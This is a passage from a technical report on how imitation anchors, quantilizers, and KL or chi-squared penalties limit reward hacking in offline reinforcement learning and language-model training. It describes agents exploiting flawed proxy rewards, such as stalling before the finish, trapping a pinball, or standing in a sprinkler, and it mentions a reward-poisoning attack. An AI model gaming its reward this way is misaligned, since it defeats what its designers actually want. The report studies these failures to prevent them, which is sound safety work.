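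Staying in the data may also keep an agent safe without making it useful. On Hopper's wider data, PSPI kept the robot upright for nearly 1,000 steps whichever reward it was trained with. It scored 101.4 with the true reward, but only 32.4 with zero rewards and 31.0 with negated ones. A hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 31 on D4RL's scale, so these last two policies probably did little more than stand still.

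### Removing the falls

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed every transition in which Hopper or Walker fell. When the data marks a fall as the end of an episode, an algorithm treats nothing further as possible, so a policy that falls could count as staying in the data forever. D4RL also records only a placeholder for the state after a fall. Removing these transitions was therefore reasonable, but the policies trained on true and wrong rewards learned from slightly different data.

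To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues also trained four of the algorithms on the true reward with the falls removed. These are the scores for Walker with data from one partly trained policy. Cloning scored 68.1 on the same data.

| Algorithm | True | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
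| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision transformer | 76.6 | not tested | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

CQL's collapse with wrong rewards is little evidence about the effect of wrong objectives, because without the falls it failed just as badly with the true reward (third column). Its pessimistic design evidently does not guarantee that a robot stays upright. Li and colleagues suspect that value learning becomes less stable when no episode has a marked ending. The same problem appears on Hopper's expert data, where CQL scored 101.2 normally, 0.6 with the true reward and no falls, and 0.7 with zero rewards.

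The change matters less for ATAC. On Hopper's partly trained data, it scored 88.1 with the true reward and no falls, still below its 94.0 with zero rewards.

### Robot arms

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues generated ten demonstrations from a scripted policy and 100 from the same script with noise added. They then tested the trained policies on goals not in the data. Averaging their results over the 15 tasks gives a success rate of 71% for cloning.

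| Algorithm | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. When the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for cloning. When the arm had to open a drawer, ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward, 35% with zero reward and 69% with the negated one, compared with 88% for cloning.

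Here too, the way episodes ended gave the algorithms information about the task. Li and colleagues marked an episode as finished when the arm reached its goal, whereas failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. An algorithm treats a finished episode as if the arm could stay at the goal forever, but a failed one leads to a state with no further records. They note that data from the original version of Meta-World, which has no such endings, would generally lack this bias.

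They therefore removed endings that marked failure in one benchmark and added endings that marked success in the other. Both choices follow from the theory and require someone to know what success or failure looks like.

### Safe data without a safety signal

The theorem's promise of safety holds even for careless demonstrators, as long as somebody removes the unsafe states from the data before training.

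Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. They deleted every transition with a safety cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the task reward alone. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, counting one where its cost equaled the limit, and PSPI did so on six. The best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset, which had access to the unsafe data and the cost limit, stayed within the limit on seven.

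On the four datasets that involve a task called "circle", ATAC and PSPI had costs two to six times the limit. The specialized algorithms also exceeded the limit on three of them. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest that better filtering might help.

The project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, recommends the approach when collecting unsafe data would be expensive, infeasible or unethical. That is an advantage over methods that need examples of failures. However, the test used the correct task reward and correct labels for unsafe transitions, so it doesn't show what happens when designers overlook a kind of harm.

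### What benchmark scores measure

Researchers who train reward models from human judgments had run into the same problem earlier. They usually tested a learned reward by training an offline agent on it and measuring the agent's true return. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) excluded D4RL tasks on which uninformative rewards worked almost as well as true ones.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the later version of that work, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced all rewards with zero or with the dataset's average. On data from a partly trained cheetah, AWR scored 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,898 with zeros. In a medium-sized maze it scored 135 with the true rewards and 35 with zeros, because the data contained trips to many destinations and only the reward identified the right one.

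If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero too, so AWR gives each logged action a weight of exp(0) = 1 and becomes behavior cloning. Shin and colleagues suggested that offline algorithms need no reward on expert data because they resemble cloning. This is only part of the explanation, since ATAC beat cloning by 41 points on Hopper with zero rewards. The survival theorem helps explain that difference.

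Varied data make agents vulnerable to a bad reward but also let them benefit from a good one. Shin and colleagues taught an agent to circle counterclockwise in an open maze by asking a person to compare short clips of movement, although none of the clips showed a complete circle.

Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and estimating a dataset's bias from the results:

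estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return among the three wrong rewards)

The estimate is infinite if even the lowest of these returns matches the best return. With ATAC's scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, the estimated bias is 100/8.5 ≈ 12 for the data from partly trained Hopper policies and 100/59 ≈ 1.7 for the cheetah data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies.

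When an anchored policy beats cloning on Hopper or Walker in the earlier results, some of the gain may come from avoiding falls rather than from the reward. Gains on HalfCheetah are better evidence that the algorithm used the reward, because that robot can't end an episode by falling.

Later work on learning from preferences has largely accepted the criticism. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets on which agents should need a good reward. On these data, IQL's anchor did not make up for a poor reward. In one task, where an arm has to press a button from above, IQL succeeded 88% of the time with the true reward, but only 10% of the time with a reward model trained in the standard way on 500 comparisons. Their own way of collecting and using 500 comparisons raised this to 67%.

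*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same datasets because agents cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) runs most of its tests outside D4RL to avoid the survival instinct. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports how well IQL performs with zero rewards on every task, as a baseline for judging the learned reward.

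### Limited harm or an ignored reward?

In these experiments, anchors kept agents from doing anything terrible when the reward was useless or reversed. This could be good news for mild optimization, but an agent that hardly uses its reward would also pass this test, and its success would then be due to the data.

The cheetah's mixed data are the best evidence that anchors limited the harm. Half of these data came from an expert and half from a policy that scores about 41. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, CQL 42.4 and IQL 37.9. All four seem to have learned to behave roughly like the worse policy, which the negated reward favors over the expert. An unconstrained agent could have earned more of the negated reward by running backward, which would have given it a true score below zero.

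This limit depends on the worst sustained behavior in the data, while a quantilizer's limit depends on the average. The two happen to agree here, since a 0.5-quantilizer over whole trajectories would also have picked the worse half, but they differ when very bad behavior is rare. On the cheetah data that include a learning agent's early attempts, IQL scored 18.1 with the negated reward, about half of cloning's 35.9. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack that exploits the same weakness by altering the logged rewards so that poor policies within the data look good and good ones look poor. This attack does more damage than flipping the signs of rewards at random.

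Elsewhere, the agents seem to have made little use of the reward. On Meta-World, ATAC did only about two percentage points better with the true reward than with the wrong ones. The decision transformer's scores hardly changed with the reward on many datasets, and Li and colleagues note that this method does not explicitly maximize returns. The random reward also contains little misleading information, because it is nearly equivalent to a constant one. Each number is independent of the state and action, so a network that averages over similar records will learn roughly 0.5 everywhere.

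The tuning also helped the agents ignore bad rewards. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of every algorithm except the decision transformer and kept the one with the highest *true* score, which designers who had only the wrong reward could not have done. In ATAC, a small β makes the policy behave more like an imitator, because the critic doesn't have to fit the logged rewards closely. With the negated reward, one of the two smallest values of β (out of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100) scored best on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with eight with the true reward.

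An agent that resists a wrong reward may also resist a correction. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents can reproduce social biases in their data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward may not easily fix this. Such resistance is partly intended if the goal is to keep an AI system close to ordinary human behavior. But it also means designers have to get the data right, because they may not be able to fix the agent's behavior by changing the reward.

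On balance, the experiments suggest that a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves well with almost any reward when the data allow only good long-term behavior. If the data also allow bad behavior, a reversed reward can lead the agent to it.

None of the three wrong rewards is a tempting proxy, meaning one that is right about most behavior but gives a very high score to something rare and harmful. In the earlier insulin example, such a proxy was right about 99.9% of the clinicians' decisions, but it led VI-LCB to choose the dangerous increase of 5 units after 10,000 decisions, for a true reward of −100. The three wrong rewards are wrong about all of the clinicians' decisions but would do far less harm, because VI-LCB would leave the dose unchanged, for a true reward of 1, slightly less than imitation earns. It would make that choice with zero or random rewards because that choice has the most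 records, and with the negated proxy because the original proxy scored it lowest.

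## Does an anchor prevent reward hacking when the reward is plausible but exploitable?

Designers may choose a proxy reward that matches what they want in ordinary situations but also gives high scores to some behavior they did not foresee. This is more likely than choosing a random or reversed reward, which designers rarely do. Three studies have tested anchors on such proxies, one with a quantilizer and two with penalties for moving away from a reference policy. The anchors usually prevented most of the damage, but they improved on the reference policy only when they were well chosen.

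### Quantilizing human play

Carey gave three standard games rewards that an agent could exploit, and collected human attempts at each.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step before the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Steps survived plus distance covered | 3,835 |
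| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

Each proxy is a reasonable first guess. In Mountain Car the finish is on the right, and in Hopper the people who leaned further forward tended to do better. But crossing the finish line in Mountain Car ends the episode, so a car that lingers around position 0.4 for another 100 steps collects about 40 more points of proxy reward than it would by finishing.

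To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human attempts by proxy reward and trained clones on the best 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, with five random seeds for each. This is filtered behavior cloning, so the experiment also tests an offline algorithm on exploitable rewards. For comparison, Carey cloned all the attempts and trained ordinary agents by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

All three trial-and-error agents exploited their proxy rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

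The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents, but these agents were easy to beat. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a clone of all the attempts. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Larger values of q there did about as well as imitation.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three games in which a quantilizer has a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball can only make the true reward lower than the proxy. Yet stricter filtering did not consistently raise even the proxy score in that game. A shortage of data may explain this, since the best 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with about 38 attempts in Hopper, and the network had to learn pinball from screen images.

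### What makes a proxy plausible

A quantilizer's guarantee requires the base distribution to have a low expected hidden cost. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a different assumption. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits:

r = average over reference behavior of [(proxy − its mean)/its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean)/its standard deviation]

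Earlier definitions of a good proxy were stricter than r-correlation. One required the proxy to be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and another limited how far the two could differ in any state. An r-correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies in roughly this way, by imagining typical behavior and looking for a reward that fits it. In their traffic simulator, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people usually do. The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's average squared error on the reference behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

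### A lower bound on the true reward

From this definition, one can work out how much true reward an anchored policy is guaranteed. First rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The difference between the proxy and r times the true reward then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under a new policy is at most √[(1 − r²) × χ²], where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Rearranging gives:

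gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The formula measures both gains relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. It applies only if everything the new policy does is something the reference policy sometimes does.

Suppose r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, so the square root is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.17. If it raises the proxy by only 0.7, it could lower the true reward by as much as 0.17.

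The same bound shows how good a proxy has to be before quantilizing is guaranteed to help. For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores, a quantilizer is guaranteed to do better than its base distribution only if the correlation exceeds the following values.

| q | Average proxy gain | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

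These requirements cover the worst possible case, and a quantilizer may do well without meeting them. In the version of the insulin example where the largest increase has a true reward of −30, the correlation is only 0.21. The bound then rules out only losses greater than 4.4 points, but the 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.2 points.

For training, Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into an objective:

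maximize proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a weaker anchor. The reference policy itself has a penalty of zero, so the policy that maximizes this objective cannot have a lower true reward than the reference, though it may not have a higher one. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

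### Anchoring to visited states

Researchers cannot compute occupancy measures directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), estimates the density ratio between them instead. It repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policy and the reference policy in the environment and records what each does.
2. It trains a discriminator network to tell the two sets of records apart. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio.
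3. It subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward at each step, which is larger where the estimated ratio is higher.
4. It updates the policy using the adjusted rewards.

The policy acts in the environment throughout training, so this is online learning. An offline algorithm would have to estimate the same ratio without running the new policy.

Four of the test environments are simulations with known true rewards. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. In the pandemic task, an agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. The glucose task is the insulin simulator described earlier, where the proxy prioritizes saving money. In the fourth, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

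The reference policy for traffic is cloned from a standard model of human driving, the one for pandemic from a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and the one for glucose from a conventional insulin controller. For the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and made 10% of its actions random.

They also adjusted the training settings so that an agent without an anchor would exploit the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

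| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Anchored actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Anchored actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Anchored occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Anchored occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
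| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, agents trained on a flawed proxy with the chi-squared occupancy anchor achieved about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward. In the pandemic task, they achieved only 11%. The pandemic proxy contains no information about political cost, and no anchor can supply that information.

The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is mixed. Chi-squared did better in all four tasks when the anchor covered states and actions. When the anchor covered states alone, KL had the higher median in traffic (−1.34 against −2.18) and in the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68), though KL's traffic results varied enormously from run to run.

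Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37. Training without an anchor lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best chi-squared and KL penalties gave 16.94 and 16.81. Action and occupancy anchors are equivalent in that task because each complete answer counts as a single action.

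### Similar actions, different outcomes

In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of distance measure and strength for the action anchor, and none had a median above the reference policy's. Slightly smaller doses look harmless individually, but their effects add up over days.

Suppose a patient starts with healthy glucose, and each decision under the reference policy carries a 1% chance of sending glucose permanently out of the healthy range. With γ = 0.99, the patient spends about half of the discounted time in the healthy range. A new policy that doubles the chance to 2% reduces this share to about a third. In a version of the task ten times as long, γ is 0.999 and the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%.

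| | Shorter task | Longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy share, reference policy | 50% | 50% |
| Healthy share, new policy | 34% | 33% |
| KL divergence between actions, per healthy decision | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Chi-squared divergence between shares of time | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The harm is about the same in both tasks, but the difference between the actions is ten times smaller in the longer one. If the proxy reward is slightly higher in the unhealthy state, perhaps because that state requires less insulin, a long enough task makes the action penalty too small to matter, while an occupancy penalty does not shrink in this way.

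Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a result for any penalty on actions that is an increasing function of an average *f-divergence*. The f-divergences are a family of distance measures that includes KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

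In the proof, the penalty is fixed before an environment is chosen to defeat it. Designers who know how long a task lasts could use a stronger penalty for longer tasks. In the example, summing the discounted KL divergence over all decisions, instead of averaging it, gives about 0.13 for both task lengths. In the actual glucose experiments, however, strong action penalties prevented the worst outcomes but produced no improvement.

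Action anchors are sometimes adequate. In traffic, they achieved most of the improvement that occupancy anchors did, perhaps because a car that stops indefinitely on a ramp has to take actions that are themselves unusual.

### How strong the anchor should be

The main results use the best strength for each anchor, chosen using the true reward, which designers would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for every strength they tried, so we can see how much the choice matters. The table gives the scores for the chi-squared anchor on states and actions, with λ as a fraction of σ. In theory, a fraction of 1 suits a proxy almost uncorrelated with the true reward, and smaller fractions suit better proxies.

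| λ/σ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

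As the anchor loosens, the true reward generally rises and then falls, which the theory of mild optimization predicts for a useful but flawed objective. The fall can be abrupt. In traffic, halving the anchor's strength from 0.1 to 0.05 turned a good median score into a disastrous one, and the runs at 0.1 already varied widely. In the pandemic task, the true reward collapsed at the next setting looser than the best one, so designers who kept loosening the anchor while results improved would have had little warning.

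Policies trained with an anchor strength of 0.2 did at least slightly better than the reference policy in all four tasks. Designers might therefore be able to choose a strength in simulations where they know the true reward and apply it to a new task, although four environments are not much to generalize from. The formula justifies a strength of 0.2 only for a correlation of about 0.98. Unless the proxies were that closely correlated with the true reward, the most successful anchors were looser than the guarantee allows.

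At a strength of 1, the glucose policy scored considerably worse than the reference, even though this is in theory the safest setting. An exact solution of the objective could not have scored below the reference with a positively correlated proxy, so the cause was probably an error in training or in the discriminator's estimates.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO's objective uses a lower bound that is looser than necessary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy for the worst of them. They find the worst case exactly. If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least:

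r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.6, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, this guarantees 0.19, compared with 0.17 under the earlier bound. The worst possible reward is low where the policy spends much more time than the reference policy does, after allowing for what the proxy implies. The correlation does not constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

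Each bound is positive exactly when g is positive and g² > (1 − r²) × χ², so the new formula guarantees an improvement for the same policies as the old one. But its guarantees are larger, and it can change which policy training favors.

Liu and colleagues call their method Max-Min. They also trained the discriminator for longer, because they found that ORPO's rough estimates let policies enter states that the reference policy never visited. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also tested ORPO with the longer training. A variant, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The table gives true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The reference policies' scores differ from those in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

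| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1.00 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −0.67 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −0.80 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| Max-Min | −0.75 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |
| Linear Max-Min | −0.68 | −9.90 | not tested | not tested |

Max-Min did better than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose tasks and worse in the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks, scoring 16.32 against 16.51 in the last. In the two tasks where it did better, ORPO with longer discriminator training was almost as good, so most of the benefit probably came from more accurate density ratios. Linear Max-Min had the best pandemic score, which suggests that knowing something about the form of the true reward can help more than general caution. In this replication, the original ORPO did worse than the reference policy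 in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

The methods differ far more in the worst case. The next table shows the score each policy would get, in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, under the least favorable reward that has the assumed correlation. The tomato scores exclude states that the reference policy never visited.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
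|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.5 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | −1.1 |
| Max-Min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.4 |

Max-Min usually scores highest here because it is trained for this measure. Every number is negative, while the reference policy would score zero, so at the assumed correlations neither formula guarantees that any of these policies is better than the reference. But Max-Min's true reward in traffic was 12.7 standard deviations above the reference policy's. These anchors did much better than guaranteed because the real errors in the proxies were far less harmful than the worst errors consistent with the correlation.

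### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues chose r by looking for good worst-case scores, which designers could do without knowing the true reward. But the choice matters a lot. They trained Max-Min with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four simulated tasks, and the policy beat the reference in only 13 of the 36 cases. For any given r, it did so in at most two tasks. ORPO, with its strength set from the same values of r, beat the reference in 15 cases.

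In the glucose task, Max-Min scored −169.3 with r = 0.1 and −48.2 with r = 0.9, compared with −79.7 for the reference policy. The lower value of r should be more cautious, because it allows for a worse proxy. Its poor score suggests a failure of training or estimation, as with ORPO's strongest anchor, so making an anchor stricter in theory does not reliably make the trained policy safer.

Another suggestion is to have experts judge a sample of the reference policy's decisions by what people really want, then measure the correlation between those judgments and the proxy. If 100 decisions showed a correlation of 0.5, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63, and cautious designers could use the lower end.

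Setting the anchor's strength from a measured correlation could go badly wrong if the harmful behavior is rare. In the original insulin example, clinicians choose the dangerous increase 0.1% of the time, and the proxy is correct for everything else they do. A sample of 100 decisions has a 90% chance of missing that increase. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the formula would set the anchor's strength to zero, even though the true correlation is about −0.18. With a quantilizer, designers can still use a sample without any harm to put an upper limit on how common harm might be.

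### What this implies for offline algorithms

None of the three studies tested CQL, IQL or another offline algorithm that learns Q-values. Carey's filtered clones come closest, and they had no clear advantage over plain imitation in two of the three games.

The results still give some reason to expect TD3+BC and AWR to fail in the glucose task, because they compare actions with those in the log, much like the anchors that failed to improve on the reference policy there. Pessimistic algorithms like ATAC should do better against exploits that lead to states missing from the log, such as blocking a highway ramp indefinitely.

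Exploits that appear in the log are harder to prevent. If the tomato-watering robot's log contained a few visits to the sprinkler, with the proxy reward recorded accurately, an algorithm that only required the policy to stay within the data could train the robot to stand in the sprinkler permanently. An occupancy penalty would discourage this because the robot would spend far more time there than the reference policy did.

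## Does the anchor hold when it is itself a learned model?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are the largest group of imitation-anchored agents. A KL penalty usually keeps them close to an imitator of human writing. Their reward often comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers.

When the anchor is a learned model of human behavior, both it and the reward are approximations. The anchor is meant to limit the effect of errors in the reward model's estimate of what people want. But the anchor can also be inaccurate, so a policy that stays close to it may end up far from what people actually do.

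### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize a learned reward before the answers get worse. Human judgments of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

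The true reward first rose and then fell, as it did when Laidlaw and colleagues loosened their anchors. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the results well:

- best of n samples: true reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and in the second, at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

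Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but it did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance from that model. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as ending training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a new law that accounts for the amount of preference data. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward.

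### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor.

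The proof constructs such a policy, which behaves like the anchor except that it produces errors above some large t with probability c/t. The average error then rises by at least about c, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the anchor produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
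|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy acts like the anchor 99.999% of the time. Its proxy reward is much higher, but its true reward has hardly changed, as long as the true reward has light tails. The word "catastrophic" is a little strong for this result, since optimization fails to help but does not necessarily do harm.

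A chi-squared penalty would prevent this policy, because its chi-squared divergence in the last row is about 100 million. The earlier guarantee for chi-squared limits holds whenever the error has finite variance under the anchor. A quantilizer caps the density ratio, which requires only that the error have a finite average under the anchor. But Kwa and colleagues show that a cap does not guarantee improvement over the anchor. Their agent is effectively a quantilizer, since it samples from the anchor's answers above some proxy score. If the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true reward back to the anchor's.

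A KL penalty works well when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that scores looked roughly normal on most samples, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

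Light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. The proxy makes errors only for answers whose quality is between −1 and 1, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to these mediocre answers, because large errors among them are much more common than exceptional quality.

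Developers can rule out enormous errors by using a bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. But a bounded reward can distort tasks where rare, large outcomes matter. For instance, a trading agent with a capped reward receives no additional penalty for losses beyond the cap.

### A stricter penalty from offline theory

Some errors in a reward model come from a lack of data, which is the problem offline reinforcement learning was designed for. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider a reward model trained on comparisons between the anchor's own answers. If its root-mean-square error on such answers is ε, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most roughly:

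ε × √(1 + χ²)

The chi-squared divergence therefore measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy. Subtracting it from the reward is a form of pessimism, much like lowering the value of poorly covered actions. The resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. Huang and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers in which a KL penalty does not do comparably well at any strength.

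Their penalty adds the chi-squared and KL divergences together. If rewards have a range Δ and the penalty has strength β, KL weighting caps the density ratio at e^(Δ/β), while the combined penalty caps it at roughly 1 + Δ/β. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap falls from about 22,000 to about 11. The combined penalty therefore behaves much more like a quantilizer than KL weighting does.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes posts. They started from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model, and changed one line to add the chi-squared term. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline.

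| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | KL only (DPO) | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods are practically tied at their best settings, and they were also close when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model. The chi-squared term mainly helps when the anchor is too loose or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage comes from the term making the anchor stricter at the same β.

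The guarantee also assumes, as offline theory usually does, that the reward behind the raters' choices is the true one. It therefore covers errors from missing comparisons but not errors from raters who prefer the wrong things.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues question the assumption, made so far in this report, that the anchor is trustworthy. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not guarantee that two things close to a third are close to each other. A policy and the people an imitator learns from can both have a small KL divergence from the imitator while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

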